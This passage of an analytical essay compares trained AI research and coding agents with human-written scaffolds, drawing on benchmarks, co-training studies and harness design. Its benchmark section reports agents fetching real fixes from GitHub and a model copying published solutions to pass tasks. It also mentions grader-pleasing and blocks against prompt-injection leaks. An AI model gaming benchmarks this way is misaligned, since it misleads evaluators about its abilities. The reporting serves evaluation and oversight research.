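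This result does not show that the trained agent beat the best transparent design. Moonshot AI declined to compare Kimi-Researcher with multi-agent workflows built on several frontier models, saying its focus was on "evaluating model capabilities". That is reasonable for a company presenting a model, but it excludes the systems that defenders of scaffolds would have chosen. A fair test would also have put the starting model into a well-built pipeline with the same tools and budget, to see how much of the 18-point gain the pipeline alone could produce. Moonshot AI itself called workflow systems "effective", but complained that they are tied to particular model versions and need frequent manual updates.

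The scores are now out of date. A table that R&D World (2026) compiled in June from the laboratories' own documents lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 64.5% on the exam with tools and 59.0% without them. Even without tools, it scored more than twice what Kimi-Researcher had scored a year earlier with search, a browser and code. The exam has also become a weak test of agents, since tools added only 5.5 points to Mythos 5's score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original exam among its legacy evaluations and uses a version called HLE-Diamond in its main index.

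### OpenAI's account of Deep Research

Moonshot AI was following OpenAI, which had released Deep Research in February 2025. Deep Research is an agent that searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and writes a report with citations. According to *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI trained it by end-to-end reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks, which taught it to plan a search, backtrack and react to what it found. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) explains that another model graded the responses, using known answers for some tasks and, for more open-ended ones, rubrics that listed what a good response should contain.

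Rubrics let developers reward a long report that has no single right answer, which removes part of the advantage that Ought claimed for process supervision. But they make the grader's opinion the target, with the usual risk that the model learns to please the grader. They also don't help with Ought's example of long-range forecasts.

Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, two leaders of the project, explained their reasoning three weeks after the launch in a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*. Tobin had worked at a startup that tried building agents as a graph of operations, in which people wrote the order of steps and language models handled some of them. He said this produced prototypes quickly but broke down in real use because nobody could anticipate every situation. The models were also often poor at the decisions the graph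 gave them, because they had been trained on similar decisions rather than those exact ones. "You get what you optimize for," he said. Fulford doubted that anyone could write a script as flexible as what the model learns, because an agent on the live web has to change its strategy in response to what it reads.

These judgements come from people presenting their own product, though Tobin had tried both methods. The published scores support them only in part. Deep Research scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, against 9.1% for OpenAI's earlier model o1, but it had browsing and code tools and ran on a version of o3, a stronger model than o1. Fulford said that much of its analytical ability came from o3's own training.

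Deep Research averaged 67.36% on GAIA with one attempt per question, 3.7 points above the previous best system's 63.64%. When OpenAI took the consensus of 64 attempts, the score rose another 5.2 points to 72.57%. Combining attempts is a scaffolding technique, and here it added more than the trained agent's lead over the previous best system, though it took many times the computation.

### The code that remains

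Defenders of structure can reply that both agents still run inside code that people wrote. Kimi-Researcher depends on a context manager and uses three tools that its designers chose. OpenAI does not let Deep Research visit or construct arbitrary web addresses, so a malicious page can't trick it into leaking a user's secrets through a link. OpenAI also keeps a blocklist to protect personal data and runs the agent's Python code without internet access. Deep Research's designers also had it ask the user questions before starting the research. Fulford said the team added this step because people rarely put all the necessary detail into a first request.

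Tobin and Fulford accept that human-written logic has some uses. Fulford thought that a human-written graph made sense for a specific and predictable workflow. Tobin advised developers to put hard rules, such as never touching a certain database, in human-written logic rather than train them into the model. A rule in code applies however the model was trained, and anyone can read it.

The success of these agents suggests that code is still worth keeping when it limits what an agent may do or supplies it with tools. The code that remains around Deep Research mostly does these two things, while the model's weights now determine what to search for next. Being able to read that code, such as a blocklist, is little help to someone who wants to know why the agent ignored a source.

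Li and colleagues describe a design that keeps more of the structure. In 2025 they saw academic and industrial developers moving from single agents towards hierarchies, in which a planner breaks up the task, a coordinator assigns the pieces and checks the results, and specialised executors do the searching and coding. Developers can train the planner end to end with a few basic tools, then place it in a hierarchy whose other parts stay modular. Li and colleagues expect this separation to make logging and auditing easier. A person could read which piece of work went to which executor and what came back, although the planner's reasons for dividing the task that way would still come from its training.

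## The case for developing model and scaffold together

Sutton's argument implies that human-designed structure becomes a burden as models improve. Engineers at Anthropic have seen this happen to parts of their own scaffolds, but they keep building new parts. They think the useful structure changes with each model, and that the best agents come from fitting model and scaffold to each other.

Engineers can change a scaffold to suit a new model, or a developer can train a model inside the scaffold people will use it with, which is called co-training. Anyone with access to a model can adapt a scaffold to it, but co-training requires access to the weights. If co-training matters a great deal, outsiders who build readable scaffolds around a commercial model will fall behind the developer's own product, however good their designs are.

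### What Anthropic removed and what it kept

In March 2026, Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic's Labs team described a scaffold that turns a request of a few sentences into a working application. It runs three agents. A planner expands the request into a full specification. A generator writes the code in "sprints", one feature at a time. An evaluator clicks through the running application as a user would, grades each sprint and sends it back if any grade is too low. Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator exchange files until they have a list of tests for it, which in one case had 27 items.

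Rajasekaran asked Claude Opus 4.5, with and without the scaffold, to build a program for making retro video games. The model alone took 20 minutes and cost $9, but the characters in its game didn't respond to the controls. With the scaffold, it took six hours and cost $200, and the game could be played. However, each setup was run only once, and the person who built the scaffold judged the results. The $200 would also have paid for about 22 attempts by the model alone.

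Each part of a scaffold, Rajasekaran writes, "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own". That assumption may no longer hold for a better model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, tended to wrap up its work early as its context window (the text it can take in at once) filled. An earlier scaffold therefore cleared the window from time to time and started a fresh agent with notes on the state of the work. This tendency was largely gone in Opus 4.5, so the resets were no longer needed.

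| Part of the scaffold | Weakness it made up for | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Context resets | The model finished early as its context filled | Removed with Opus 4.5 |
| Sprints | The model lost its thread during a long build | Removed with Opus 4.6 |
| Evaluator | The generator overrated its own work | Kept, but moved from every sprint to the end of the build |
| Planner | Given a bare request, the generator built too little | Kept |

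Rajasekaran first tried to find the stale parts by cutting the scaffold back radically, but then could not match the original's performance or tell which parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better. Without sprints, Opus 4.6 worked coherently for more than two hours on a music production program. The evaluator still caught serious gaps, such as audio clips that couldn't be moved along the timeline and a record button that didn't record. The planner and evaluator together accounted for less than $11 of the run's $124.70 cost.

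Rajasekaran concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost when the work is at the edge of what the model can do alone, and that this edge moves outward with each model. So better models change which scaffolds are useful, but they don't shrink the set. This is a builder's judgement based on a handful of runs rather than a measurement.

The change also left a supervisor with less to read. The lists of tests, which had described what each piece of code was supposed to do before the model wrote it, presumably disappeared along with the sprints. The specification and the evaluator's reports remained, so a person could still compare what the agent was meant to build with what it had built, but had less information about the steps in between.

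Some scaffolding only becomes useful with a better model. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) gives the example of compaction, where the model summarises its own history to free up space. On BrowseComp, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% whatever its compaction budget. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 84%. The later models may simply be better at searching, so the rise can't all be credited to compaction, but Sonnet 4.5's flat score suggests that compaction didn't help it.

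The same guide advises developers to keep structure that lets people control or inspect an agent's actions. When an agent acts through a command line, the scaffold receives only a string of text, which looks much the same whether the command is harmless or disastrous. A call to a dedicated tool has named fields, so a program can log the call, block it or hold it until a person approves. Anthropic recommends such tools for actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a similarly designed hosted service, which stores a permanent log of each session outside the scaffold so that the log survives when engineers replace the scaffold. The service also keeps passwords out of reach of the environment where the model's code runs.

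On this view, logs and limits on action can outlast any particular sequence of steps. Deep Research divides the work in roughly the same way. The view offers little to someone who wants a readable pipeline for its own sake, since Anthropic's engineers expect to discard the order of the steps first.

### Fitting the model to the scaffold

*HarnessX* (2026), which describes a system for improving an agent's model and scaffold together, gives the main argument for co-training. Training can only reward abilities that the model uses. If a fixed scaffold never provides the tool or information that calls for a certain ability, the model never uses that ability, which limits how much it can improve through training.

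Co-training has a cost, because a model can learn the quirks of its scaffold along with the task. The KwaiKAT team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a Chinese coding model, lists three such dependencies:

- Format. The model gets used to one way of writing tool calls and makes more errors when the format changes.
- Context. It expects its history in a certain order and does worse when a scaffold rearranges it.
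- Control flow. It relies on the scaffold to tell it when to reflect or stop, and plans badly without those prompts.

*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (Tang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of what co-training adds. The study used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, to repair software, starting from a scaffold with only a command line. During training, a much stronger model read Qwen's runs, looked for recurring problems, and wrote new tools and hooks to deal with them. Hooks are code that sends Qwen a message at certain moments, such as a warning that it is repeating itself.

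The program tested each change to the scaffold on fresh attempts. It measured the share that succeeded and the share that were usable for training, since a task on which every attempt gets the same score provides no training signal for GRPO. It kept the change only if at least one share rose and neither fell.

Later in training, for example, the model ran fewer tests on its repairs, even though it had a testing tool and received reminders. In a change that was accepted, the stronger model rewrote the tool that prepares a patch so that it ran the relevant tests automatically. This added a compulsory check much like the validation stage of Agentless. Nobody had planned the check in advance, and it is written in ordinary code that anyone can read.

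Tang and colleagues then tested two trained models in both the original scaffold and the evolved one. Both models had seen written hints during training, and neither had them in the test. These are the average scores over SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro:

| | Tested in the basic scaffold | Tested in the evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in the basic scaffold | 38.3% | 41.5% |
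| Trained as the scaffold evolved | 39.1% | 44.9% |

In this experiment, the evolved scaffold added 3.2 points to the score of a model trained without it and 5.7 points to the score of the model trained with it. The difference of about 2.5 points is the benefit of training the model and scaffold together. It is statistically significant, but smaller than the 3.2 points the scaffold added without co-training. The co-trained model also did no worse than the other model when it had no tools.

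The timing of the search mattered too. When Tang and colleagues searched for a good scaffold with the model held fixed, then trained the model inside it, the average was 41.7%. But a fresh copy of the base model, trained from the start inside the finished evolved scaffold, came within a point of the full method on every benchmark, so a good scaffold can be reused once someone has found it.

These results come from one small model and one kind of task, and the team trained each configuration only once. A larger model might already handle much of what the new tools do.

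Joint development also doesn't guarantee that both the model and the scaffold improve. *CoTrace* (2026) recorded the source of gains on 102 command-line tasks. In one setting, the agent went from 78 to 88 solved tasks, with scaffold changes adding four and model changes adding six. In another, it went from 65 to 69 through scaffold changes alone, and the procedure rejected all three proposed model updates.

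### METR's test of the developers' own products

If co-training gives developers a large advantage, their models should do best in their own products. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tested this in February 2026. It measures an agent's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the agent completes about half the time. People had asked whether METR was underestimating models by running them in its own general scaffolds instead of Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI had put so much work into.

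METR (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in a plain ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, a more structured scaffold. Before every action, Triframe uses one model call to generate a strategy, several to generate possible actions, and more to rate them. It then takes the highest-rated action. METR had not tuned its ReAct scaffold or Triframe to a particular family of models.

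METR used a bootstrap to check whether the differences in time horizon could be due to chance. It drew many random samples from the results, with replacement, each the same size as the original set, and compared the two time horizons in each sample. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so the results favor neither. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so the results lean towards Triframe. Neither difference is significant by the usual standard, which would require one side to win about 97.5% of the samples.

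A failure to find a difference is weaker than a finding of equality. A figure of 50.7% means that the best guess is no difference, but it doesn't reveal how large a difference the data could have missed. METR also names several limitations:

- Claude Code and Codex may need more tokens. METR gave Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million and GPT-5 16 million. It repeated the Claude Code test with 32 million, and the result barely changed.
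- OpenAI had a version of the model made for coding, GPT-5-Codex, which might suit Codex better. METR doubted that it would more than double the time horizon, which still leaves room for a considerable gain.
- METR's software for running the two products was rough, and some extra prompting might have helped moderately.
- People mostly use these products interactively and correct the agent as it goes, whereas METR's tasks have no human in them.

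The run logs support the last point, since GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. Preliminary measurements also suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so each product was compared with whichever of METR's two scaffolds seemed to suit its model better. Coding products sometimes win clearly, as Claude Code did on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research.

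Even so, this is evidence against the strong version of the lock-in argument. Two general scaffolds that METR had not fitted to either model family performed about as well as products that developers had optimised for their own models.

### Invented fields in an edit tool

METR's test covered models from 2025, and some evidence suggests that newer ones are more sensitive to the design of their tools. In July 2026 the software developer Armin Ronacher investigated a fault in Pi, a coding agent that can run models from several companies. Pi's tool for editing files takes a list of replacements, each with two fields, `oldText` and `newText`. *Better Models* (Ronacher, 2026) reports that two of the newest Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes added a third field that doesn't exist, such as `requireUnique` or `oldText2`. Pi rejected these calls and prompted the model to try again. In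 the calls Ronacher inspected, the text of the edit was correct. Older Claude models did not make the mistake.

The failure depended heavily on context. Ronacher couldn't reproduce it with a simple request to edit a file. In one user's long session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time, but Ronacher used that session because it triggered the failure, so 20% is not an estimate of how often Pi's users normally encounter it.

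Ronacher hypothesises that Anthropic now trains its models inside Claude Code or something very similar. Claude Code's edit tool has a simpler format than Pi's, with one old text, one new text and one optional extra field. It also accepts alternative names for fields and silently drops fields it doesn't recognise. A model that adds a stray field during training would still complete the task and earn the reward, so nothing would discourage the habit. The model might also learn that an edit can end with one optional extra field. In Pi's format it has no learned name for that field, so it makes one up, which would explain why Ronacher saw more than a dozen different names.

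The explanation fits the details well, but nobody outside Anthropic can check it, because the company hasn't published how it trains these models. The Codex models that Ronacher tried didn't have the problem. If the explanation is right, the problem is an example of the format dependency that the KwaiKAT team described.

The practical damage is modest, because a rejected call only needs a retry. Anthropic's "strict" mode, which stops the model from writing any field that the tool doesn't define, eliminated the fault in Ronacher's tests, although it limits how complicated a tool's definition can be. An outsider could also copy Claude Code's format. Ronacher worries about the trend, since Opus 4.5 had adapted to unfamiliar edit tools exceptionally well. The more training happens inside one dominant scaffold, the more all the others will have to imitate it.

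### Experiments on transfer between scaffolds

Anecdotes about commercial models can't separate skill at a task from familiarity with a scaffold, so some researchers have trained models themselves and then switched the scaffold. *Playing with Fire*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, did this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The researchers used three scaffolds that differed in how much of the game state the model had to work out for itself.

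A model with 4 billion parameters, trained to play Hanabi, improved greatly in the scaffolds it trained on, but the improvement didn't carry over to an unseen scaffold that required basic knowledge of the game. Further training in one scaffold could even make it worse in another that it had already trained on. A model with 120 billion parameters, which played Hanabi better to begin with, improved in all the unseen scaffolds after similar training. The researchers infer that transfer depends on how competent the model is before this training. They tested only two models, but if the finding holds generally, lock-in should be weakest for frontier models on familiar tasks such as coding.

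*AgentSpec* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when builders add modules to a model that has already been trained. The experiments used another 4-billion-parameter model and DeliveryBench, a simulation in which an agent earns money by delivering goods around a city. The model's hourly profit was −3.07 without training and 5.80 after training with GRPO.

They then attached a ReAct loop with one of three memory modules, which store lessons from earlier experience for later use. The trained model's profit fell with every module, to between 4.03 and 5.02. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to act on the kind of input it was trained on and couldn't use the extra material.

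A different training method, SUPO, avoided this. It works in the same way, except that after every eight actions the model has to summarise what has happened so far and continue from the summary. Without memory modules, the SUPO model earned 5.48, slightly less than the other model. With the same three modules, it earned between 6.57 and 8.27. It had been trained to work from summaries, so it could use the notes the modules supplied.

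The memory modules caused the clash, but another kind of scaffolding helped. When Chen and colleagues had several copies of the GRPO model debate each decision, its profit rose to 7.87, the second-best result for any trained model. This evidence comes from one small model in one simulated city.

The SUPO result is encouraging for transparent design because a supervisor can read a summary written every eight actions. A developer who wanted a readable agent could train the model to work with readable notes or inside a fixed graph of tasks. Outsiders can do this too, but only with models whose weights are public.

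Training in several scaffolds at once is an obvious remedy for lock-in, but it has worked better in some experiments than in others. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on runs from four scaffolds. It gained less than one percentage point on average in those four, and showed no significant gain in a fifth that it hadn't seen. By comparison, the choice of scaffold made a difference of 7.13 points. But the model solved only about 2% of the tasks in the worst scaffold and 9% in the best, so the results may reflect the limits of small models more than lock-in.

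Other results are more positive. In *DCAS* (2026), a model that learned to plan by imitating runs from one scaffold kept the benefit in newer versions of that scaffold and in scaffolds it had never seen. *Harness-S* (2026) trains a model to succeed in a basic scaffold at tasks it could previously manage only in modified versions of that scaffold. The gains carried over to Claude Code, although performance still depended on the scaffold.

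### How far outsiders fall behind

Later comparisons with newer models agree with METR's. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (October 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, a later model than the ones that caused problems for Pi, on a set of hard tasks. The model passed 36, 37 and 36 tasks in three runs in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal loop, and 38 in OpenCode, an independent coding agent. On a larger set, averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. This comes much closer than METR's result to showing that the two scaffolds perform equally, because the interval rules out any large average difference.

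The picture varies more from one benchmark to another. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared the two developers' products with the best outside scaffold running the same model:

| Benchmark | Claude Code's lead | Codex's lead |
|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench | +3.50 points | −2.67 points |
| ALE-CLI | +1.14 points | −2.15 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | −7.94 points | −4.76 points |

These figures slightly favour outsiders, because the best of several competitors is often partly lucky. The largest gap is also only five tasks out of 63. Still, a developer with a strong home advantage should not lose four of six comparisons.

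A good scaffold can also suit models that its maker never trained. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), a test of work with very long inputs, OpenAI's Codex was the best of four scaffolds for every model in the main comparison. These included models from MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, so co-training with OpenAI's models can't explain why Codex did best with them.

Lock-in for frontier models therefore looks real but weak. It shows up in details such as the fields of an edit tool, and probably changes scores by a few points on some benchmarks. It is stronger for small models, which is a problem for outsiders who want to train their own. But most of the outside scaffolds in these comparisons are loops, and only Triframe fixes much of the order of the model's work. The results therefore show that an outsider's loop can match a developer's loop, but not that an outsider's pipeline would do as well.

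Lock-in could also grow or fade depending on how developers train their models. The KwaiKAT team trains its model in Claude Code, Codex, OpenHands and several other scaffolds, and randomly changes tool names and output formats so that the model can't rely on any one version. Moonshot AI likewise varies the scaffold when training Kimi K3, according to Le and colleagues. A company that sells access to its model has more reason to do this than one that mainly sells its own coding product, because customers who buy access use many different scaffolds.

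## Evidence from coding benchmarks

In 2024, a pipeline outperformed the open-source agents, but nearly all the third-party scaffolds that have kept up with Claude Code and Codex are loops. This change is easiest to follow in coding, because people have run both kinds of scaffold on SWE-bench since then.

### The pipeline's lead in 2024

Xia and colleagues built Agentless, the pipeline from the Requests example, to test whether software repair needs an autonomous agent. The pipeline has three stages: localisation, repair and validation. In 2024, using GPT-4o, it solved 96 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite (32%) at about $0.70 per issue, and no open-source agent had scored higher.

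Xia and colleagues attributed the agents' poor performance to the models. An agent loop requires the model to call tools in the right format, choose well among a huge number of possible actions, and recognize misleading information. Models in 2024 struggled with all three, and one bad step could spoil the rest of a run. The argument holds only while models remain bad at these tasks.

GPT-4o and Claude both have scores on SWE-bench Verified in both kinds of scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a 2026 survey, reports the GPT-4o scores, and Yang, Wang and colleagues report the Claude scores.

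| Model | Agentless pipeline | Agent loop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 23.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 50.8% | 49.0% |

The pipeline's lead shrank from 15.6 points to 1.8, and the 1.8 overstates its advantage because the pipeline chose among 40 patches while the loop had one attempt. If sampling and selection gave Claude about the 12 points that Kimi-Dev later gained from them, its pipeline would have scored below the loop with a single patch. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but the next two versions of Claude Sonnet scored 62.3% and 72.7% in loops, both above 60.4%, the best pipeline score that Yang, Wang and colleagues list.

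### Kimi-Dev, a model trained for the pipeline

The 60.4% is from the paper's own model, Kimi-Dev, which was built from Qwen 2.5-72B, a general open-weight model, in three training steps. The first step used about 150 billion tokens. About 70 billion came from code changes on GitHub, including 50 billion in the pipeline's format, and the rest was repeated synthetic text with reasoning and agent-style interaction. In the second step, the model learned to imitate reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, another model, in two roles. A BugFixer finds the right file and edits it, and a TestWriter does the same for a test that reproduces the bug. The last step was reinforcement learning on code editing. Problems that the model had failed in all 16 attempts were left out at first and brought back once it had improved.

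In use, the two roles check each other. The pipeline discards tests that don't fail on the broken code, then runs each remaining test file with and without each of the 40 patches. Patch $i$ then gets the score

$$S_i = \frac{\sum_j \mathrm{FP}(i,j)}{\sum_j \mathrm{F}(j)} + \frac{\sum_j \mathrm{PP}(i,j)}{\sum_j \mathrm{P}(j)}.$$

$\mathrm{F}(j)$ and $\mathrm{P}(j)$ are the numbers of checks in test file $j$ that failed and passed before the patch. $\mathrm{FP}(i,j)$ counts the failures that patch $i$ turned into passes, and $\mathrm{PP}(i,j)$ counts the passes it preserved. The first term rewards a patch for fixing the bug, and the second for not breaking anything else. With only three patches and three tests, this method beat a majority vote among 40 patches. It is also easy to audit because anyone can look up which tests counted against each patch.

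The pipeline produced at least one correct patch in 30 tries for 73.8% of the issues, but it selected a correct one to submit for only 60.4%.

Yang, Wang and colleagues then took the original Qwen model and the versions saved after each training step, and fine-tuned each on recordings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet working in SWE-agent, which runs a model in a loop. With about 100 recordings, the fully trained version matched the best score the original model reached with all 5,016, using a forty-eighth as many tokens. Skills learned in separate, checkable stages evidently carried over to work without fixed stages.

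The pipeline's contribution is less clear. After training on 200 recordings, the version previously trained only on the reading material performed about as well as the fully trained one, and that material included agent-style interaction. Without any recordings, reinforcement learning on the pipeline made the model perform worse in the loop, perhaps because it had overfitted to the pipeline's format.

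Other results favoured using the finished model in the loop rather than the pipeline. With ten attempts per issue in the loop, it solved 74.0% of the issues at least once, about as many as it had with 30 in the pipeline. It also kept solving more issues when allowed over 70 turns, while the version built on the original Qwen stopped improving at around 50. Yang, Wang and colleagues conclude that pipeline training is best treated as preparation for an agent. In their comparison, the much smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 60.7% in OpenAI's in-house agent scaffold with one attempt per issue, slightly more than Kimi-Dev did with 40 patches.

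### From 65% to 97% in a minimal loop

In 2024, SWE-agent showed that purpose-built search and editing commands helped GPT-4 Turbo a lot. Its developers later dropped those commands in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a plain command line, in what the SWE-bench team calls "just a simple ReAct agent loop". The core is about 100 lines of code, although Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, puts the whole package at about 9,000 lines.

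In 2025, this scaffold solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified with Claude Sonnet 4. By February 2026, the best official score was 76.8%, with Claude Opus 4.5. On 1 September 2026, the SWE-bench leaderboard run by Vals AI, a company that tests models, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% for $1.29 per issue and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% for $0.10. Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores are so close to the maximum.

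The scaffold stayed minimal throughout, so the models must account for nearly all of the rise. The mini-SWE-agent code does not pick out suspicious files, require a test that reproduces the bug or compare patches. In the SWE-agent prompt that Yang, Wang and colleagues describe, the old stages remain as advice to explore the code, reproduce the error, edit, rerun the test and try edge cases, but the model can skip or repeat any of these steps.

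Many models now follow such a routine without a pipeline's code enforcing it. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of coding work beyond fixing issues, found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 ran many more tests towards the end of their runs in mini-SWE-agent, though Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, spent between 30% and 58% of its time testing, building and checking code in each of three scaffolds. However, a supervisor loses the pipeline's guarantee that every stage will happen, since a model can skip one on any given run.

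The 97% result doesn't show how well a pipeline would do today, because Vals AI ran Opus 5 in a loop but not in a pipeline. Opus 5 might well score in the nineties in a pipeline such as Agentless too. The loop also left only 15 of the 500 issues unsolved, so even a perfect score would be only three points higher.

A minimal loop also favors some models over others. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 33.6% in Vals AI's runs, while OpenAI reported 62.4% with its own scaffold. Some of that gap may come from the reasoning setting, which OpenAI set to high and Vals AI leaves at each provider's default.

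### What a passing score is worth

SWE-bench has had faulty tasks from the start. Xia and colleagues reviewed SWE-bench Lite by hand and found that 4.3% of the issue reports contained the exact fix, another 5% contained a misleading one, and a further 10% left out critical information.

Internet access created a new problem because agents could look up the real fixes on GitHub. In early runs for *What Does a Harness Buy?*, DeepSeek and Qwen models with web access fetched the real fix in 71% of attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off network access. On SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied published solutions word for word on 351 tasks counted as solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. Blocking the network doesn't prevent a model from using fixes it memorised in training.

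This kind of cheating biases comparisons between designs. Agentless gives its model no command line or browser, so the model has little chance to look up the answer. An agent that runs in a loop with open network access can look it up, and its score may then include issues it didn't solve itself.

A patch can also pass the tests without cheating and still not be good enough to merge. In March 2026 METR published a study in which four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches as if deciding whether to merge them, mixed with 47 human patches that the projects had accepted. The maintainers weren't told which were which. They approved only 68% of the human patches, so METR adjusted its results for their strictness. Even after that adjustment, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's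 conventions, and others broke other code or failed to fix the problem.

METR warns against reading this as a limit on what the models can do, since a human developer would get comments and try again. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the patches came from one scaffold, so we don't know whether maintainers would like patches from pipelines better or worse. Pipelines like Agentless may do worse at reusing a project's helper functions, as in the Requests example, but it would be easy to add a stage that looks for them.

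### One model in several scaffolds

Scaffolds can differ more in their scores on harder benchmarks. The table below lists cases from 2026 in which people ran the same model in at least two scaffolds. The first row comes from Vaughan's *Harness Performance on Terminal-Bench* (2026), and the next two come from Terminal-Bench's official leaderboard. The SWE-bench Verified scores come from Vals AI, and the last three rows come from Dan and colleagues.

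| Benchmark | Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code, 58.0% | Terminus-KIRA, 74.7% | 16.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPT-5.5 | Terminus 2, 78.2% | Codex, 83.4% | 5.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Claude Fable 5 | Terminus 2, 80.4% | Claude Code, 83.1% | 2.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.5 | Factory, 76.2% | mini-SWE-agent, 82.6% | 6.4 |
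| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code, 85.8% | mini-SWE-agent, 88.6% | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Inkling | Pi, 84.1% | OpenCode, 91.6% | 7.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Kimi K3 | Pi, 96.0% | OpenCode, 97.7% | 1.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | GLM-5.3 | mini-SWE-agent, 95.6% | Pi, 96.6% | 0.9 |

These scaffolds are all essentially loops, some bare and some with many extra tools. No scaffold is always best. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent each appear in both columns. *When Agents Fail* ran four models in four scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2, and the best scaffold varied by model. The largest gap between scaffolds was 18.0 points, for a MiniMax model.

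The larger gaps need careful interpretation. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench fixed 28 of its 89 tasks, and Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists resource budgets too tight for valid solutions among the faults. Those limits would have affected slower scaffolds more, which may partly explain Claude Code's poor result in the first row. On SWE-bench Verified, mini-SWE-agent beat Claude Code with Opus 4.8 but cost more, at $1.92 per issue compared with $0.67 for Claude Code.

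Chance accounts for some of the rest. *What Does a Harness Buy?* compared changing the scaffold with rerunning the same set-up on 45 hard issues. In the median case, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of the issues, and so did a new scaffold. Switching models changed 26%. The study did find real effects for particular pairs of scaffold and model. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it didn't ask the model to continue when a length limit cut off its answer. A flaw like that is weak evidence about whether loops or pipelines are the better design.

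Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, put the leaderboards through a statistical model. It treats an agent's ability as a sum,

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{model}} + \gamma_{\text{scaffold}} + \delta_{\text{pair}},$$

where the last term covers anything special about one model in one scaffold, along with differences between runs. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the model accounts for 88% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 8% and the pair for 4%. On SWE-bench Verified the shares are 81%, 14% and 5%, counting only the 35 runs whose models and scaffolds both appear in several combinations.

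By Bulut's estimates, if an average agent has an even chance of solving a Terminal-Bench task, a scaffold one standard deviation better than average would raise that chance to about 61%, and a model one standard deviation better would raise it to about 82%. The model matters far more, but the scaffold's eight per cent still corresponds to a useful gain of 11 points. The leaderboard also includes some weak models. The few best models would be closer together, so the scaffold would matter relatively more to someone choosing among them.

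These figures cover only the scaffolds that people chose to enter, and teams choose their models and scaffolds together, so Bulut doesn't interpret them causally. A scaffold that doesn't suit the task can still lower a model's score substantially. On *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a 50-issue leaderboard at Princeton, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 72% in SWE-agent and 40% in a generalist scaffold, which cost about a fifth as much to run.

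Richer loops do better on some kinds of work. *SWE Atlas* reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models improved notably when moved from mini-SWE-agent to Codex and Claude Code, where they searched and ran code 1.5 to 2 times as much. On the repaired SWE-bench Pro tasks, by contrast, mini-SWE-agent kept up with two scaffolds that offer more tools, except with Inkling, where it fell slightly behind OpenCode. Dan and colleagues attribute only 0.3% of the variation in those outcomes to the scaffold. That benchmark is also nearly saturated, since Opus 5 solves 99.4% of it in Claude Code.

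The best models score about 34% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. But Terminal-Bench's published results for this version show each model in a single scaffold.

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested which components of an agent loop matter. One component was a written plan that the model updates as it works and sees at every turn. The plan helped weaker models solve more tasks. Stronger models solved about as many tasks with the plan as without it, but they cost less to run because they repeated fewer checks after an edit. Adding a plan that people can follow therefore made the agent more readable with little or no loss of accuracy.

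### Structured scaffolds in 2026

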